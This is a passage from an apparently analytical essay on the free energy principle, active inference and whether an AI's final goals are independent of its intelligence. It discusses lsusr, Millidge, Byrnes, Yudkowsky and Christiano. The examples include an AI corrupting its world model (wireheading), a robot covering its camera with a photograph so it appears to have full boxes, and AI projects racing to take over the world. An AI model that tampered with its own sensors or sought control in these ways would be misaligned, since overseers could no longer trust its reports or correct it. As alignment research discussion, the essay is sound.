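A preference can also look like a habit until the precision changes, and an unusual belief about how likely an outcome is can look like an unusual view of how much it matters. An agent's choices also don't show how much it values outcomes that were never possible. If the woman has only chosen between money and chocolate, her record fits any preference for a day at the beach.

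A researcher can narrow down these possibilities by varying the task, measuring the body or asking the woman what she wants. This may be enough in practice if the remaining explanations all predict the same choices in the situations that matter. But it doesn't identify her final goals, because explanations whose predictions have matched in every situation so far can differ in a new one.

### Whether anyone can test the free energy principle

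*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint, argues that the free energy principle is unscientific and that neuroscientists should abandon it. It says the principle's supporters count every outcome as evidence for it, relabel ordinary feedback control as active inference, and have not produced "a single novel, testable, and non-retrofit prediction" about brains or behavior. Gomez-Marin raises a similar but milder worry in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*. He accepts that neuroscience needs theory, but warns that by trying to understand everything in principle we may explain nothing in practice.

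The usual defense is that the free energy principle is a tool for building models, like a principle of mechanics, and that only the models are tested. Suppose a physicist hangs a one-kilogram weight on a spring that she thinks has a stiffness of 100 newtons per meter. Using the principle of least action, she calculates that the weight should bob up and down every 0.63 seconds. If it takes 0.9 seconds, she keeps the principle and concludes that the stiffness is about 49. She can check this by adding another kilogram, which should stretch the spring by 20 centimeters instead of the 10 expected at a stiffness of 100.

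This defense is reasonable if someone makes the second measurement. Isomura and colleagues did something similar when they estimated thresholds from ten sessions and predicted the next 90. They concede that the free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data, so showing that it fits is not enough to validate it. Their experiment is a counterexample to the preprint's claim if neurons in a dish count as evidence about the brain. A critic could answer that the predictions succeeded because of their network model, whose learning rule can be written without mentioning free energy.

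Hohwy defends the free energy principle by comparing it with evolution. People can invent a story about how any trait increases fitness, but biologists still accept evolution because they have detailed evidence for it. In *A preposterous principle?*, he admits that there was not yet strong evidence that free energy minimization is ubiquitous. The principle is still a theory of the brain and not just a modeling tool, because a finding could refute it. It requires signals that travel down the brain's hierarchy to carry expectations about precision, and Hohwy says it would be false if they did not.

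Millidge thinks the free energy principle's usefulness matters more than whether it can be refuted. The principle of least action unified an existing field and led to new results in physics. In 2020, he thought it was too early to tell whether the free energy principle would be as productive. He also points out that its mathematics requires a system in a steady state, and no living thing is exactly in one because living things age and die. Physicists can treat a planet as a single point because the error is tiny, but he says nobody knows how much error the free energy principle can tolerate.

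The comparison with mechanics also limits what the free energy principle can show about goals. The principle of least action works with a spring of any stiffness, so a wrong guess about the stiffness doesn't count against it. If an agent's preferences are like the stiffness, a wrong guess about them doesn't count against the free energy principle either, but then the principle can't determine them. Someone who defends the free energy principle as a modeling tool therefore can't also use it to show that all agents have the same final goal.

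## Whether final goals stay independent of intelligence

Some writers argue that minimizing surprise limits what an intelligent agent can want, which would be an exception to the orthogonality thesis. The LessWrong user lsusr gives the example of a "predictive processor", a network of neurons that constantly predicts its own input and changes itself to reduce its errors. Predictive processing, the theory that brains work this way, is closely related to active inference. lsusr writes that such a network values minimizing surprise even before anyone gives it a task. On this view, the network is "non-orthogonal" and can't have just any final goal, because every goal it has must in some sense minimize free energy.

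The same post makes an exception for people, who gamble and seek novelty. lsusr's explanation is that the human brain also learns from dopamine, which reinforces behavior that evolution favored. So even on lsusr's account, the claim applies only to pure predictive processors, which humans are not.

### Learning to predict

A commenter replied that lsusr had confused learning to predict with planning to be unsurprised. Suppose a program has learned from five years of records to forecast whether a café will be busy in the evening, which it is half the time. Its forecasts could not change evenings that were already over, so training could only make it better at forecasting. If it has no other clues, the best it can do is give a 0.5 probability that the café will be busy each evening, with an average surprise of 0.69 nats.

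Suppose also that the owner closes the kitchen early whenever the program forecasts a quiet evening. If the program always forecast a quiet evening, 95 percent of evenings would be quiet, and its average surprise could fall to 0.20 nats. A program that planned ahead to reduce its surprise would do this, but nothing in this program's training rewarded planning. The commenter similarly argues that the initial training of large language models reduces their errors in predicting text, but doesn't train them to manipulate the world to make future text easier to predict.

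lsusr conceded that the network in the post does no strategic planning, and fell back on a narrower claim. Someone could train a network connected to cameras and robots to play chess, build cars or take over the world, but could never train it to maximize its own error. This seems right. A woman who trains her dog with biscuits can't teach it to avoid getting biscuits, because she would have to reward it with biscuits for not getting any.

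The commenter answered that this limit holds at every level of intelligence. The clever dog can't learn the trick either, so the limit doesn't link an agent's goals to its intelligence. Other agents can also still have the goal. A second network could learn to maximize the first one's error, perhaps by showing it random pictures, and the second network's own error would fall as it got better at this.

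### Protecting the world model

lsusr took a different approach in a follow-up post, *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*. Armstrong had already made an exception to the thesis for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. lsusr thinks this exception is much larger than it looks, because an AI that acts on the physical world is part of that world, and so is the machinery it thinks with.

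The post describes an AI with a world model, a value function that scores possible worlds, and a search function that looks for actions with high scores. A powerful enough search function may find that the easiest way to get a high score is to corrupt the world model so that it shows a perfect world, which is a form of "wireheading". lsusr argues that the designer can prevent this only by adding "don't break the world model" to the value function, and that a powerful AI therefore can't have just any values.

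One commenter replied that the rule doesn't have to be a separate goal. An AI that wants to do something difficult needs an accurate model to do it, so it has an instrumental reason to protect the model. Another said that it depends on what the AI's goal was. If the AI wants a high reading on its paperclip counter, tampering with the counter achieves that. If it wants real paperclips, it can use its current, uncorrupted model to evaluate tampering. The model predicts few paperclips, so the AI rejects the plan.

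The second reply seems decisive to the extent that an AI can have a goal about real paperclips at all. One of the post's own suggestions also counts against its conclusion. According to lsusr, one can make a world model change the world by forcing it to predict the outcomes one wants, and the search function will then make them happen. Active inference does nearly the same with prior preferences, and the method would work as well for paperclips as for any other outcome.

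### Which errors the agent minimizes

William Ratoff is more hopeful in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (2021). He argues that future AIs with general intelligence will have a predictive-processing architecture, perhaps because it is the easiest to build or the only one that works. He argues that AIs with this architecture will come to share our moral motivations, "regardless of their initial motivation set".

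In *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), Beren Millidge reconstructs the argument that such an AI would be safe. The AI learns to predict human behavior, which is mostly moral and rarely includes attempts to take over the world. If it then acts as it predicts a person would, it won't try to take over the world. Millidge agrees that this AI would probably be safe, but he thinks nobody would bother to build it, because it would behave like an average person and there are already plenty of average people.

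His main objection is that predictive processing is a procedure for reducing errors and doesn't specify which errors to reduce. Two programs that have studied the same million chess games could reduce different errors. One reduces the difference between the moves it predicts and the moves people make. If people usually miss a certain winning move, this program will miss it too, and more reliably as its predictions improve. The other reduces the difference between the current position and a position in which it has won. If its owner replaces that target with a position in which it has lost, it will use the same knowledge of chess to lose.

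Millidge makes nearly the whole argument from free preferences to open goals. He says that priors replace utilities in predictive processing agents, that an agent can have any priors, and that predictive processing is therefore an example of orthogonality. But he justifies replacing utilities with priors by citing the complete class theorem, which doesn't support this step, because with a fixed loss function, changing the prior changes only how much each state matters. The softmax recipe can turn utilities into priors without the theorem.

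He also calls orthogonality an "unarguable mathematical distinction" between an objective and the algorithm that optimizes it. That definition makes the thesis too easy to prove, because any objective can be paired with any algorithm on paper, though the algorithm may be hopeless at that objective. A program that improves its guesses step by step can find the lowest point in a valley, but it can't find a password, because a nearly correct password works no better than a random one. The thesis is about which capable agents can exist, so its defenders have to show that a capable agent can pursue the goal in question.

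### A principle that covers every agent

Suppose Nora wants to run a marathon and Paul wants to sleep until noon. If every agent minimizes free energy, both of them do, so the principle is compatible with both goals. If minimizing free energy is instead a particular goal, such as making the future as predictable as possible, some agents may lack it. The orthogonality thesis requires only that an agent could pursue paperclips at the expense of predictability. Defining every agent as a free energy minimizer would not rule out that agent, because it would then count as minimizing free energy too.

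According to *The Problems with Prediction*, some supporters of predictive processing think it explains how living things organize themselves, while others think it should explain only how brains work, or only some of what brains do.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and critic of the free energy principle, compares it with Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of physics that applies to both atoms and stars. It would be nonsense to say that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics. Planets obey the same mechanics without burning hydrogen, so the explanation has to come from facts about stars. Byrnes thinks people make the same mistake when they say that an organism learns a model of its surroundings in order to minimize free energy. An organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings would have no use for a model, yet the principle would still apply to it.

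He suggests testing any claim that the principle implies some behavior by trying to imagine a very simple thing that keeps itself intact without behaving that way. The same test works for final goals. A robot might keep its battery charged and its joints oiled only so that it can fold laundry. The principle applies to the robot because it keeps itself intact, but survival is not its final goal.

A universal law can still rule things out, as conservation of energy rules out a machine that does work forever without fuel. The free energy principle could likewise rule out certain goals if no agent could have them and persist. One candidate is the goal of taking oneself apart, but a machine with this goal would last until it achieved it, and it might need to be highly intelligent for years if it first had to build the tools. The analogy with conservation of energy is also weaker than it looks,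 because people can have the goal of building a perpetual motion machine even though the law prevents them from achieving it.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends the principle as a general framework but concedes that it is not a theory of agency. The principle covers only a system's beliefs about the present. Active inference adds beliefs about the future, which the reply equates with goals, and a rule for choosing actions. The reply treats both additions as assumptions that the principle inspired but does not imply. It finds the usual transition from the principle to active inference unconvincing, but cites evidence that the transition is real in neural tissue, from an experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play a simulated game of Pong. If the reply is right, the principle can't favor one final goal over another, because it doesn't include goals.

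Another defender of the principle, commenting on Byrnes's post, says that a reward function and a distribution over actions and outcomes can express roughly the same things, but thinks using the distribution could make AI safer. Researchers would record how people make decisions in some field, train an AI to reproduce both their actions and the results, and then gradually shift the preferred results while keeping the actions typical of people. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because many human actions, such as brainstorming, are invisible, and inventing something requires actions that aren't in the records. Even if the method worked, the researchers would be choosing the AI's goal.

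### Changing what a paperclip maximizer wants

The usual example of an arbitrary goal is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Yudkowsky points out that if aliens paid us a million dollars for each paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce, and we would remember to grow food in the meantime. This planning involves purely factual questions, so he thinks an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do it equally well.

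In active inference, one can test whether final goals are independent of intelligence by keeping an agent's world model and replacing its preferences. Suppose a robot has a coil of wire and two machines. One machine turns the wire into paperclips 90 percent of the time, and the other turns it into fishhooks 80 percent of the time. Each ruins the wire the rest of the time. The robot learns equally little from using either machine.

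| Preferences | Expected free energy, paperclip machine | Expected free energy, fishhook machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 paperclips, 0.05 fishhooks, 0.05 ruined wire | 0.39 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 paperclips, 0.90 fishhooks, 0.05 ruined wire | 3.00 | 0.68 |

The new preferences reverse the robot's choice without changing its beliefs about the machines, but they will affect what it learns later. A robot that makes fishhooks all year will learn more about the fishhook machine, just as Torresan and colleagues' agents learned more or less about the grid depending on their preferences. Two robots that start with the same knowledge and different goals will therefore end up knowing different things. This alone doesn't make either less intelligent, since a robot can study the other machine if that would help.

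Writing goals as probabilities creates a difficulty for a paperclip maximizer, because P(o|C) can't represent wanting ever more paperclips without limit. Suppose each additional paperclip doubles the preferred probability. If there is only enough wire for three, the preferred probabilities of having zero, one, two and three paperclips are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. If there is no upper limit, no such distribution exists, because the terms would sum to infinity. In any distribution over infinitely many numbers of paperclips, the probabilities must approach zero, so the agent must prefer some number of paperclips to some larger number.

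The problem is easy to avoid. A modeler can cap the number of paperclips, which is reasonable if the supply of metal is finite. Or she can drop the requirement that the preferences add up to one, since the total cancels when the agent compares two plans. She would also have to make the preferences strong enough to outweigh the agent's bonus for information, or the agent would sometimes gather information instead of making paperclips.

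### Seeing paperclips and having them

A preference for seeing paperclips is different from a preference that they exist. Suppose a robot can either spend the day filling a box with paperclips, which works 90 percent of the time, or leave the box empty and tape a photograph of a full box over its camera.

If the robot's preferences are over what its camera shows, with a probability of 0.95 on seeing a full box, working has an expected free energy of 0.02 and taping the photograph over the camera has 0.05. The robot therefore works, but only because an uncovered camera gives it 0.33 nats of information about the box. Raising that preference to 0.99 makes the robot cover its camera instead, because working then has an expected free energy of 0.14 and taping up the photograph has 0.01.

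If the preferences are over the box itself, with a probability of 0.99 for a full one, working still has a risk of 0.14, but the photograph has a risk of 4.61 because the robot's model predicts that the box behind it would be empty. Active inference allows both kinds of preference, though a modeler can't always convert one into the other. But a preference over states depends on which states the model contains. If the robot's model doesn't distinguish paperclips from hairpins, a box of hairpins will satisfy the preference.

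Yudkowsky accepts that some designs can have only goals about what they sense, such as a reward signal. One is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that would be hard to give a goal involving diamonds in the outside world. This doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which requires only one suitable design.

But Yudkowsky reports Paul Christiano's more general worry that perhaps only goals about sensory data can stay stable in powerful AIs that revise themselves, because people can directly check only what sensors record in training. Christiano doesn't think this is the most likely possibility, but he thinks it deserves a significant probability. If it is true, the thesis would fail for many goals, including most that people would want an AI to have.

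### Desires stored as beliefs

David Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not unreasonable. His view that reason doesn't determine what we want is a precursor of the orthogonality thesis. Active inference represents what an agent wants as probabilities, which could seem to make wants subject to reason again, since it is rational to adjust probabilities to the evidence.

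Whether final goals stay independent of intelligence depends on which version of predictive processing one means. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, distinguish two. In one, the agent acts on "optimistic priors", meaning that it believes it will get what it wants and acts to make this true. In the other, the agent chooses between plans by comparing their expected free energy. They say that the two versions give strikingly different accounts of motivation and that the literature does not distinguish them.

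In the first version, learning can destroy a goal. Suppose a robot's desire for a full box consists of a belief, with odds of 99 to 1, that the box is full. It looks inside and the box appears empty, which is nine times as likely if the box is empty as if it is full. Its odds fall to 11 to 1. After two more such looks they are about 1 to 7, and the desire has almost disappeared. A robot that learns faster loses its goals sooner, so its goals aren't independent of its intelligence.

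Its designer could protect the belief from evidence, but the robot would then be certain that the box was full and would have no reason to order more wire. Storing the preference separately avoids both problems. After three looks at an empty box, the robot's forecast changes, its preference stays at 0.99, and it has a reason to start work.

Byrnes makes a similar point about brains. People are surprisingly resistant to wishful thinking; he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a wad of cash. He thinks a good design has to separate plans and desires from beliefs and update them in different ways, whereas supporters of the free energy principle mix them. The senses show what the right prediction would have been when a prediction about the world fails, but nothing shows which action would have succeeded when an action fails, so the brain needs another way to learn. *A reply to Byrnes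 on the Free Energy Principle* answers that the two processes still work together in one brain and that studying the combination is also useful. That may be true, but describing the combination with one equation doesn't show that the two parts learn in the same way.

Yudkowsky argues that beliefs and preferences should behave differently in an agent that can revise itself. If the agent understands how its sensors work, it will want them to correct its belief about the color of the sky. It has no similar reason to let a sensor reading change its preference for paperclips, because it doesn't expect that change to produce more paperclips.

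Even a goal that is stored separately can change as an agent learns. Jessica Taylor argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. Suppose a robot prefers "bent wire that holds paper" and then discovers plastic. It now has to decide whether plastic clips count. Its original preferences don't settle the question, so two robots with the same preferences might decide differently.

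### Possible goals and likely goals

An April 2026 essay on LessWrong, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, accepts that paperclip maximizers may be possible but argues that competition makes them unlikely. An AI with a fixed goal such as making paperclips has to work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes. An AI that values intelligence for its own sake supposedly avoids this work and so tends to win. The essay does not predict that the winners will be kind to humans.

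The essay argues from human history that goals become broader as intelligence grows. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants mapped the radiation left over from the early universe. But the essay admits that people who study the early universe still want sugar and status, so the example shows new goals being added more clearly than it shows old ones disappearing.

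The usual reply is that a paperclip maximizer can do science and gather resources as a means to paperclips, so it isn't at a disadvantage. According to the essay, this shows only that an AI can behave as if it were curious, not that its goal would survive repeated competition and self-revision. That is fair, but the supposed advantage of valuing intelligence is doubtful, because "intelligence" is at least as hard to define in terms of particles as "paperclip". An AI that valued intelligence would have to keep translating its goal too.

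A slight disadvantage from having a certain goal could matter a great deal over a long competition and hardly at all in a short one. In a comment on Yudkowsky's entry, Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world, each with productivity that varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project that is 5 percent less productive on average still has about a 48 percent chance of winning. He notes that the disadvantage grows over time if the randomness averages out. By the same arithmetic, the weaker project's chance falls to about 30 percent if the randomness averages out over 100 independent periods, and to about 5 percent over 1,000.

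Christiano also suggests how some goals could be harder for an AI to maintain than others. Some of an AI's many internal processes may spread because they are good at spreading, not because they serve its goal, and suppressing them takes constant effort. An AI that only wants to expand its influence might need less of this effort than one with a more specific goal. He offers this as one way the thesis could fail and adds that most of the plausible ways would be bad for people.

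The essay concedes that a paperclip maximizer might have to win only once, since taking control early could end the competition, and it calls this possibility the real crux. The essay replies that staying in control is also difficult, because the AI would have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate unfamiliar threats. But these difficulties only give the AI reasons to become more intelligent to keep control, without giving it a reason to stop wanting paperclips.

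The complete class theorem doesn't establish how likely any goal is. Under the theorem, every admissible rule is optimal for at least one prior or is a limit of such rules, but the theorem doesn't assign probabilities to the rules or the priors. The gardener with the lemon trees should follow the forecast if her prior probability of a mild night is between 0.25 and about 0.84. The theorem holds however that prior is chosen. If we picked it at random between 0 and 1, there would be a 59 percent chance that she should follow the forecast, but if she knows that only one night in twenty is frosty where she lives, she should always leave the trees out.

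The theorem would also hold if competition eliminated every gardener but one. If her rule was admissible, it would still be optimal under some prior, but the theorem would not explain why she survived and the others did not.
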